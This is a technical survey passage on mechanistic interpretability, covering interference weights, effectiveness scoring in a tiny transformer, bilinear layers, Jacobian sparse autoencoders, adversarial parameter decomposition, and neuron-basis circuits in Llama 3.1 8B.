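Suppose feature 1 writes along (1, 0) and feature 2 writes along (0.6, 0.8). A later feature that reads along (1, 0) picks up all of feature 1, but also 0.6 of feature 2. Reading along (1, −0.75) still gives 1 for feature 1, but 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for feature 2. The best direction for reading feature 1 therefore tilts away from feature 2, and its cosine similarity to feature 1's writing direction is 0.8. If the two features wrote along perpendicular directions, each could be read along the same direction it writes.

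*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured this similarity in published SAEs. It averaged about 0.8 across most layers of Gemma 2 9B and about 0.55 in the early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B it was well below the Gemma values throughout.

Choosing a reading direction perpendicular to the other features works only while there are enough dimensions. If a third feature writes along (0, 1), the reading direction (1, −0.75) picks up −0.75 of it. Feature 3 then has a virtual weight of −0.75 to whatever reads feature 1 this way, even if the network has no use for the connection. In two dimensions, no direction is perpendicular to both feature 2 and feature 3, so any way of reading feature 1 picks up at least one of them.

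### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study such connections by re-examining the toy network with the pentagon. The network computes x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so WᵀW holds the virtual weights between the five inputs and the five outputs. The network only has to copy each feature to its own output. With enough hidden dimensions, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. The pentagon has those five weights of 1, but also ten of 0.31 and ten of −0.81. Anyone who kept every weight with an absolute value above 0.5 would therefore count fifteen connections as useful when only five are.

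Interference can be defined precisely in at least two ways. One definition is the difference between the observed weight and the weight that an uncompressed network would have. Another is that a weight is interference if removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. The loss-based definition is easier to apply to a real model, since nobody has the uncompressed network to compare with.

Olah and colleagues also trained two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the output weights of two small language models, which suggests that those models also have interference weights.

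In these simple networks, the useful weights were mostly the largest ones. But in a harder version, where the network had to combine 128 features in 16 dimensions according to a sparse random matrix, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

Testing each weight by removing it is impractical in a large model, since 10 million features form 100 trillion pairs. Measures that take less compute multiply each weight by how active its two features are, and in the toy networks they looked promising for keeping the weights that matter most. Olah and colleagues call all of this very preliminary. They think safety researchers can probably mostly ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. They mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a network fail).

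### A small transformer in 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer small enough to write out completely. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its context window holds 1,024. It has no normalization steps, so the products of its matrices are the same on every input.

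They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out every route:

| From | To | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| tokens and positions | next-token scores | 21.0 |
| tokens and positions, through a head | next-token scores | 83.9 |
| tokens and positions | transcoder features | 21.0 |
| tokens and positions, through a head | transcoder features | 83.9 |
| transcoder features | next-token scores | 16.8 |
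| tokens and positions | tokens and positions (for attention scores) | 104.9 |

The first row, for example, has one weight for each pairing of 5,120 tokens and positions with 4,096 possible next tokens. The routes through attention have four times as many weights because there are four heads. The total is about 331 million weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original transformer. With the transcoder's error added back in, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs.

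The expansion adds no information, because the 16.8 million direct weights from one token to the next are computed from two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total. Training therefore can't set each weight separately. Improving one connection changes others, and some of those changes will be useless or harmful.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

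effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and p lists the model's probabilities for those tokens. Varₚ(a) is the variance of a, with each token counted in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over a large body of text. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The result approximates the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the predictions with and without the weight. It is measured in nats, as is the loss.

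For a weight w that affects the score of only one token, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the strength of the source and pⱼ is the probability of the token that the weight promotes. Take an input where s is 1. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.5 contributes ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125. A weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 contributes only about 0.00045. The second weight is three times as large but almost 280 times less effective, because other parts of the model have already ruled that token out.

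Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Removing the weight of 1 in the example would lower the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.27. The loss would rise by 0.62 if that token is correct and fall by 0.38 if it isn't. When the token is correct half the time, as the model predicts, the weight's helpfulness is 0.12, close to its effectiveness. If the token were correct only 30% of the time, the same weight would be harmful, with a score of −0.08.

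Effectiveness takes little enough compute that the team measured it for all 331 million weights, over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute for any weight that doesn't lead directly to a next-token score, so they measured it for selected examples and random samples.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". It predicts "E" because that is the only continuation that all three routes through the model score fairly highly. On its own, the direct route from the current token ranks "Mrs" first, the attention route ranks "ely" first, and the MLP route ranks "ATION" first.

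The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which is none of these. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the predictions, it makes them worse. It does little damage because other routes make "utions" less likely. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the rest of the top few are also plausible endings in capital letters.

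This is unusually clear evidence of interference. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so the strange result can't come from a badly trained dictionary. The narrow residual stream is an obvious explanation, since nothing in training would make this weight large if it could be set separately.

Large weights can be informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights on Arabic tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

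Effectiveness was most useful for a feature that fires on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but the attention route carries almost exactly the opposite input from positions. The two add up to a nearly constant amount, so the feature does not appear to detect where a token is. The most effective weights include strong negative ones from spaces and other whitespace, which a list of the largest positive weights would have missed. On both line breaks and spaces, attention to words such as "public" provides evidence that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the feature from firing on spaces.

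### How many of the weights matter?

When Turner and colleagues removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, the loss rose slowly at first:

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

For comparison, the full model's loss is 3.38, and assigning every token equal probability would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, and in each of the six families the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

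Unfortunately, many helpful weights remain. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive helpfulness on average. Across the whole model, that would be around 158 million weights, more than 50 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Counting only weights whose benefit is statistically clear still leaves tens of millions. *Visualizing Weights* left open how much the long tail of small weights matters, and in this model at least, one can't dismiss it as noise.

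However, about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. Keeping 2.4% would leave about 8 million weights, still more than the original model has but far fewer than 158 million. These figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage. When the team kept only the most effective 1%, the model performed much worse.

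Turner and colleagues conclude that better scores won't help much and that researchers need different units. Suppose any of 100 tokens that end a word can come before any of 100 tokens that start one. Connecting the tokens directly takes 10,000 weights, all of them helpful. A single "the word has ended" unit in between would need only 200. The lack of such units could plausibly explain the density, but nobody has yet found a set of units that makes this transformer sparse. Training also stopped while the model's loss was still falling, and some of its transcoder features are polysemantic, so a better-trained model might look different.

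### What does a dictionary feature do?

Even without a complete map, the weights may show what a single feature does. Liu and Deng compare SAE features in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B with the fixed matrices around them, which requires no text. Multiplying a feature's reading direction by the matrix that turns tokens into vectors gives each token a score for how strongly it might switch the feature on. Multiplying its writing direction by the final matrix gives each possible next token a score for how strongly the feature promotes it. They also multiply the writing direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads, to see how the feature affects which tokens those heads attend to.

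They count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this test, on average, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama promote a coherent group of next tokens. The exact shares don't mean much, because they depend on cutoffs Liu and Deng chose. With looser or stricter cutoffs, the figure for Gemma 2 9B ranges from 50% to 10%.

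The pattern across layers is more stable. In Llama, features that recognize particular input tokens are common in the first layers and almost disappear after the first third of the network. The share of features that promote particular next tokens rises from near zero at the start to more than 50% in the final layer. In Gemma, which uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, both kinds are common near the start and end and rarer in the middle.

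Liu and Deng tested the predictions by removing features on prompts where they were most active. Across 16 layers of the two larger models, removing a semantic feature typically changed its top token's score by 0.8 to 7.1. Removing a non-semantic feature at the same position changed that token's score by about 0.1 or less. The evidence that semantic features have the larger effect is convincing, but the size of the gap is less so. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the two features' writing directions but not the features' activations, so the semantic feature they removed may have been much larger. In the last few layers, the result also follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because there is little computation between the feature and the final matrix.

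We learn more from the attention results about features that have no obvious meaning in words. Some features direct nearly all of a head's simulated attention to a few others. In each test, removing one of these changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much, at the median, as removing a comparison feature. In Gemma, the number of such features rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama, which doesn't alternate, doesn't show this pattern.

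These scores are virtual weights, so some of them will be interference. Requiring a coherent group of tokens filters out some of it, since random interference should rarely promote ten related words. But the Arabic tokens promoted by the French feature show that interference can also favor related tokens. The simulated attention also makes every feature compete with every other, even those that never appear together in real text.

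### Layers that multiply

Another option is to change the architecture so that its weights are easier to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study neurons that multiply two totals together instead of passing one total through a nonlinear function:

(w · x)(v · x)

With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the neuron outputs x₁x₂, which is the AND of two binary features. In general, each output of such a layer is a sum of terms like x₁x₂ with fixed weights. A virtual weight therefore connects a pair of input features to an output feature, and it applies exactly to every input.

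For one output feature, these weights form a table with a row and a column for each input feature. A standard method called eigendecomposition rewrites the table as a sum of squares. For the AND neuron it gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only one feature is present, the two squares cancel. If both are present, the negative square is zero and the output is 1.

Pearce and colleagues found almost the same arrangement in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One feature promotes positive words such as "good" when the current word is "not" and the context suggests a negative word. Its table has two dominant squares, with coefficients of 0.62 and −0.66. Sentiment alone activates both, so they cancel, but adding "not" strengthens the positive one. These two squares alone gave values that correlated at 0.66 with the feature's real activation.

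The researchers picked this example because it was clear, but simple tables seem to be common. Across three language models, two squares were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only inputs where the feature was active. The researchers also used only the weights of a separate network that reads handwritten digits to design patterns that made it misread images as a chosen digit. They used the same trick as in the reading direction (1, −0.75) to keep each pattern from also triggering detectors for other digits.

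Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers perform as well as ordinary layers given the same training time, and slightly worse given the same amount of data. But bilinear layers don't remove interference, because the features still share a narrow residual stream. They also make the map of connections larger, since 1,000 input features form about 500,000 pairs for each output. In deeper models, researchers still need SAEs to find the features.

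### Training features to have few connections

If the density comes from the choice of units, as Turner and colleagues suspect, training could look for units with fewer connections. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and add a penalty for connections between them:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

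Here x and y are the layer's input and output, x̂ and ŷ are their reconstructions, and Jᵢⱼ is the slope of output feature i with respect to input feature j. These slopes form the Jacobian matrix. Each SAE keeps only the k most active features, so at most k² slopes matter on any token. For two dictionaries of 32,000 features and k = 32, that is 1,024 slopes instead of about a billion. Training the pair of SAEs takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

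In the language model Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes, while the reconstructions stayed almost as good and the features about as easy to interpret. Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model with random weights. Its connections were much less sparse, and the penalty made less difference, which suggests that the method finds structure learned in training.

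Farnik and colleagues tested whether the slopes also hold for larger changes by lowering input features, whose median activation was 2.5, by 1. The slope predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. Most of the failures involved output features that were close to switching on or off.

However, unlike virtual weights, these slopes depend on which MLP neurons are active, so the method can find few connections on every token but different ones from one token to the next. The penalty can also favour the wrong units. In the earlier example with neurons R and S, the slopes on a red square add up to 2 with separate "red" and "square" features, but only 1.41 with a single "red square" feature. So far the method handles one MLP layer at a time and hasn't produced a circuit that spans a whole model.

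## Can the weights themselves be divided into mechanisms?

Farnik and colleagues adjusted the features to make the connections between them sparse. Parameter decomposition instead starts from the connections and treats a feature as whatever a piece of the weights reads or writes. A piece counts as needed only if the output depends on it, so the method should be less likely than a dictionary of activations to pick up patterns the network never uses.

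*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to decompose a whole language model this way, though the model was small.

### Pieces that read one direction and write another

Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix and has the form UVᵀ. It reads the activations x along the direction V and writes along the direction U, so its output is U multiplied by V · x. If V is (1, −1), U is (2, 1) and x is (3, 1), the reading is 3 − 1 = 2 and the output is (4, 2). Whatever the input, the output lies along (2, 1), and mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. The full matrix is then

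W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition.

Any matrix has endless decompositions of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one that meets four requirements:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
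3. The pieces it doesn't need can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as a single piece. The third requirement is the least obvious, and most of the method is designed to enforce it.

### Why "in any combination"?

Suppose that on some input, most of the network gives a word a score of 5, while piece A adds 3 to the score and piece B subtracts 3:

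| | Score |
|---|---|
| both kept | 5 |
| both removed | 5 |
| only A removed | 2 |
| only B removed | 8 |
| half of A removed | 3.5 |

Someone who only tried removing both at once would conclude that neither matters. Under the third requirement, the network needs both on this input, because removing either one alone changes the score.

A weaker rule would also allow decompositions that explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate piece for every text in the training data. Each piece alone gives the right output on its text, and a last piece holds the rest of the weights. The pieces add up to the original weights and the network needs only one per text, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. The stricter rule excludes it because the output must also be right when some of the other texts' pieces stay in.

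The same rule blocks the extra "red square" unit that a sparse autoencoder learned in the earlier example. Suppose one piece sends (1, 0) to neurons R and S when a picture shows something red, and another sends (0, 1) when it shows something square. A third piece that sends (1, 1) for red squares could replace the first two on those pictures, but if all three were kept, R and S would receive (2, 2) instead of (1, 1).

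The rule could also help combine explanations of how the model handles single inputs into an explanation of the whole model, which is hard to do with attribution graphs for separate prompts. If the unneeded pieces really are harmless, the pieces needed for one text can be combined with those needed for another, and the combined set should still work on both.

### Learning which pieces the network needs

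Nobody can test every combination, so the method trains a second network, the causal importance function, alongside the pieces. It looks at the model's activations and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays as it is. A piece with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, and one with g = 0.4 can have any mask from 0.4 to 1.

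The masked reconstruction loss measures how much the masks change the model's predictions:

D(f(x | W), f(x | W′))

Here f(x | W) is the original model's prediction for input x, W′ is the sum of the masked pieces, and D is the KL divergence. Giving every piece an importance of 1 would make this loss easy to minimize, so a second term penalizes importance. The importance g should then stay high only where lowering it would damage the predictions.

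### From attributions to an adversary

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with it. Each piece was a full set of weights for the whole network, so a thousand pieces took a thousand times the network's memory. Researchers had to specify in advance how many pieces the network uses on each input, and the method worked only for a narrow range of numbers. It also used gradients to choose the pieces, and gradients can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing a piece.

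Their replacement, published in June 2025, addressed all three. Its rank-one pieces are much smaller. One from a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. The causal importance function replaced both the gradients and the fixed number of pieces, and the values of r were random. This version recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model the team tried, including two on which the first version had failed.

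However, random masks can easily miss the worst combination. Suppose 100 unneeded pieces each shift an output, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1, so that together they cancel. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3, but keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones shifts it by 5.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which came out in May 2026, adds an optimizer that searches for the values of r that increase the loss most. Training must then keep the loss low under both random and adversarial masks.

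VPD also adds a penalty for pieces that the network needs often. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed single pieces that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the reading was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative. The older penalty did not favor splitting them, because it gave the same total penalty to one piece needed at 512 of 1,024 tokens as to two pieces needed at 256 tokens each. The new term multiplies each piece's frequency by a logarithm that grows with that frequency, so the penalty is about 4.5 for the single piece and 4.0 for the pair.

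### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The team decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. The decomposition started with 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. The model needs 205 of them on an average token. For comparison, the 24 matrices could have a combined rank of up to 18,432.

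How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones stay in:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| unneeded pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows when in its training the original model had the same loss. The model had already reached a loss of 3.02 with 8% of its training compute, so the pieces it supposedly needs leave out much of what it learned later, even though 3.02 looks close to 2.71. Other methods may do no better. The only figure of this kind that Bushnaq and colleagues found for another method is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features in a single layer of GPT-4, though percentages from such different models are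 hard to compare.

### Is this better than a transcoder?

The team replaced all four MLP layers at once with either VPD's parts or transcoders. VPD damaged the model less for a given number of active parts, whether the team counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP layer or individual parameters.

The comparison favours VPD, as the team admits, because they trained its pieces to reproduce the model's final predictions but trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they matched the training objectives, VPD's lead disappeared. However, VPD still did better on tests that differed from its training objective, whereas the transcoders tended to do well mainly on the objective used to train them.

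VPD's parts aren't clearly easier to understand than those of transcoders either. In one test, a language model saw several texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. It scored better than transcoders trained on the studied model's final predictions.

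VPD differs most clearly from transcoders in feature splitting. When the team trained VPD with between half and four times the usual number of pieces, the number that stayed in use was always between 6,500 and 7,000. This differs from the earlier figure of 9,972 because they counted somewhat differently here. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. Researchers using VPD therefore don't set the level of detail by choosing a dictionary size, which removes one arbitrary choice, though the results are still sensitive to the strength of the penalties.

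### One attention mechanism, several heads

Transcoders replace MLP layers and leave attention alone. VPD treats an attention matrix like any other, and its pieces can extend across all the heads in a layer. If a query matrix and a key matrix are each a sum of pieces, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of pieces, and each pair contributes

(V_q · x) × (U_q · R U_k) × (V_k · y)

Here x is the residual stream at the attending token, y is the stream at the token it attends to, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The middle factor doesn't depend on the text, so it shows the distances at which two pieces raise or lower the score.

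The second layer has six heads, and its query and key matrices use only 15 and 48 pieces, which makes 720 pairs. One head, which researchers would usually simply label the previous-token head, gives most of its attention to the previous token, but several others also attend strongly to recent tokens. A single pair of pieces seems to produce this attention in all of them. The model needs both pieces at nearly every token, and their middle factor is largest at short distances in most of the heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing other query pieces had no visible effect.

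The model may spread this over several heads because each head can only copy a limited part of the residual stream. If the heads read different parts, together they could bring forward more information about the previous token than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that they do read different parts.

The same query piece also pairs with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair works at longer distances and directs attention to the last boundary in the text. A more specialized pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", but it often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. Giving a piece a grammatical label can hide such errors.

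### Why "her" follows "The princess lost"

To trace a circuit through all four layers, the team looked for the pieces that matter for one prediction and used gradients to estimate how strongly each affects the others. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The circuit for this prediction has 150 pieces, and its two strongest routes are easy to follow.

The first route starts at "princess", where pieces in the first MLP layer respond to words associated with women. Attention in the last layer copies this information to "lost" and raises the score of "her". When the team removed the last piece on this route, the model's top prediction became "his". The second route starts at "lost", where pieces in the third MLP layer detect a verb and raise the scores of pronouns. One piece on the first route also responds to scientific text, so not every piece has a single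 role.

When the researchers searched for a circuit without the adversary, they found one with six pieces, which are almost exactly the strongest parts of the same two routes. This circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But when the adversary can put back any combination of the other pieces, the probability falls below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger circuit. The six pieces can produce "her" on their own, but they don't include whatever stops the rest of the model from producing something else.

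Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many small circuits in the literature, found without such a test, are probably incomplete in the same way. The test may be somewhat too harsh, though, because an adversary with only one prompt to attack can exploit accidental interference on that prompt.

A circuit for "The prince lost his crown" shares 95 of the 150 pieces. The search without the adversary again found six pieces, and with only those six, the model produced "his" for the princess sentence. So "his" seems to be the default, which information from "princess" overrides.

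### Making every emoticon look surprised

If a piece really reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should have a predictable effect. The team found a piece in the third MLP layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. When they replaced its writing direction with the one that promotes the letter "o", the model completed emoticons as ":o".

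Goodfire's *Paper Summary* compares the edit's side effects to those of fine-tuning and acknowledges a remaining gap, but the detailed results are less favorable to the edit. The researchers also trained small additions to the same matrix for the same purpose. With only 10 training examples, these additions disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less. The researchers also chose emoticons because the model had unusually clean pieces for them. The edit is therefore good evidence that this piece does what its label describes, but it doesn't show that decomposition is the best way to edit a model.

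### How hard should the adversary search?

VPD's predictions hold up against a short adversarial search and collapse under a longer one:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. The longer searches therefore come close to destroying the model while changing only pieces that the method has marked as unneeded.

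Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits contribute small amounts of noise that normally cancel, like the 100 pieces above. An unrestricted adversary could always pick circuits whose noise adds up, but we would probably still want to call those circuits unneeded. To keep the adversary from exploiting this noise, the test uses the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch, so the adversary has to find a combination that does damage across many texts. The results in the table come from this restricted test, so noise is a less convincing explanation for the damage. The team thinks a much more robust decomposition is possible but doesn't know how much robustness is enough.

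The method also relies on the network using different mechanisms on different tokens. If the network used two mechanisms in the same matrix on every token, the loss would not favour separating them.

### Decomposing only what matters for a task

The most immediate obstacle to using VPD on larger models is the amount of computation it requires. Going by its published dimensions, the causal importance function alone has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. Training ran for 400,000 steps, each with several passes through the model.

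In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), a workshop paper for the ICML machine learning conference, Vigouroux and Sharkey avoid much of this by decomposing only the mechanisms behind chosen inputs. Running the ordinary method on those inputs alone doesn't work well, because it determines what a piece does only along the directions those inputs use. Its behavior along other directions is left arbitrary, so removing the piece can disrupt unrelated text.

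Their method therefore trains on the chosen inputs and ordinary text at the same time. On the chosen inputs, the adversary can remove the leftover Δ, so the pieces have to reproduce the output by themselves. On ordinary text, Δ stays in place and computes everything the pieces don't.

They first checked the method on toy models and two short prompts. They then applied it to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. They found 1,638 pieces, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model made of only these pieces predicts CSS much as the original does, but on English it keeps predicting "the". Some pieces are surprisingly specific. For example, one responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it damages predictions mainly in CSS.

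The strongest test used a 12-layer model and two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 pieces. Removing the ones specific to these prompts erased both completions and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the writing directions of two pairs of pieces, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The swap also worked in ordinary code, and the model still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts.

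The swap is more convincing than the removal because training doesn't reward pieces for working after a swap. The researchers tried only those two pairs, so they didn't pick the best result from many attempts. But a short memorized phrase is about the easiest thing to edit, and general knowledge will probably be harder.

The method can also miss duplicate mechanisms. If two mechanisms do the same job, the pieces need only reproduce one of them, and the other can be left in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with deliberate duplicates, and their method missed many of them. They also found early signs that the CSS decomposition missed duplicates, but found no such signs in the Python one. Someone trying to erase dangerous knowledge from a model could therefore remove every piece the method found and still leave a working copy behind.

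### Are these the network's own mechanisms?

Bushnaq and colleagues say that pieces meeting all their requirements would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but a footnote adds that one would first have to accept that real networks have true mechanisms. One way to look for evidence is to run the method twice from different random starting points. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when each piece in one full decomposition is matched with the most similar piece in another, the average cosine similarity is 0.48 for writing directions and 0.51 for reading directions. So although the number of pieces is stable, the pieces themselves vary much more between runs.

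Some of this disagreement is harmless. A mechanism may need several rank-one pieces, and then only their sum matters. For example, the weights into neurons R and S can be split into a "red" piece and a "square" piece:

| | to R | to S |
|---|---|---|
| "red" piece | 1 × red | 0 |
| "square" piece | 0 | 1 × square |

The weights can also be split into one piece that sends half of (red + square) to both R and S, and another that sends half of (red − square) to R and the negative of that to S. Both pairs of pieces add up to the same weights.

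The choice between them can depend on the data. In the earlier dataset, 60% of the pictures were red squares, 10% red circles and 10% blue squares. With "red" and "square" pieces, the network needs 1.4 pieces per picture on average. With the sum and difference, a red square needs only the sum, because the difference is zero, while a red circle or a blue square needs both. The average is then 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1. The penalty on importance therefore favours the sum and difference, even though R responds only to colour and S only to shape. Real features vary in strength, so the difference would rarely be exactly zero, but the example shows that the result of decomposing the weights can still depend on the data.

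On the two Python prompts, Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted decomposition of the four-layer model used 77 pieces, while the full decomposition used 1,708. Pieces that always act together on the chosen inputs can merge into one, so the data partly determine what counts as a single mechanism.

Listing the pieces also doesn't fully explain the computation. In an MLP layer, the pieces of the first matrix affect those of the second through the layer's neurons, and when several pieces write to the same neuron, their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. The circuit for "her" summarizes each of these interactions with one gradient, so the diagram alone isn't enough to compute the model's prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues have early evidence that the interactions are simpler than they might have been, but a full account would still have to explain how the pieces interact through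 the neurons.

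## Are single neurons good enough as the parts?

Neurons are already part of the network, so a circuit that uses them as nodes has no reconstruction error, and every researcher starts from the same list of nodes. Dictionary features and pieces of the weights have to be learned by a second training process, and different runs give different results.

Two results from 2023 helped persuade researchers to stop treating single neurons as the parts of language models. Bricken and colleagues had a person score the neurons of their one-layer transformer on a 14-point scale. As Cammarata recalls, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Cammarata and other OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe each neuron in an older model and then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. By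 their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

Neurons also seemed to make bad circuits. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than SAE features.

### Which numbers are the neurons?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this comparison used the wrong numbers. The neurons' activations are the numbers in the middle of an MLP layer, before the layer multiplies them by its second matrix. Earlier circuit studies had used the layer's outputs, which come after that step.

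Suppose a neuron is active at strength 2, and the second matrix multiplies this by (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the layer's output is (1, 1, 1, 1). A circuit needs only one node to represent this if its nodes are neurons, but four if they are outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Arora and colleagues studied, each layer has 4,096 outputs, and one neuron can affect all of them. The outputs also have no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to mean anything.

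On the same subject-verb tasks, switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, and Arora and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how researchers estimate which neurons matter.

### A better estimate of each neuron's effect

Marks and colleagues estimated a node's effect by averaging a slope over ten points. Arora and colleagues instead use RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input. As in an attribution graph, the attention patterns and normalization stay fixed at their actual values.

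The neurons themselves need more care, because Llama's neurons are gated. Each one computes two totals, g and u, and its activation is

g × σ(g) × u

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If g is 2 and u is 3, σ(g) is 0.88 and the activation is 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.28. If u is −3, the activation is −5.28, so these neurons can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

RelP treats 0.88 as a constant. Multiplying each total by its slope then gives 2 × (0.88 × 3) = 5.28 for g and 3 × (0.88 × 2) = 5.28 for u. These shares sum to twice the neuron's activation because both totals get full credit for the same product. RelP therefore halves each share to 2.64, so that they sum to the activation of 5.28.

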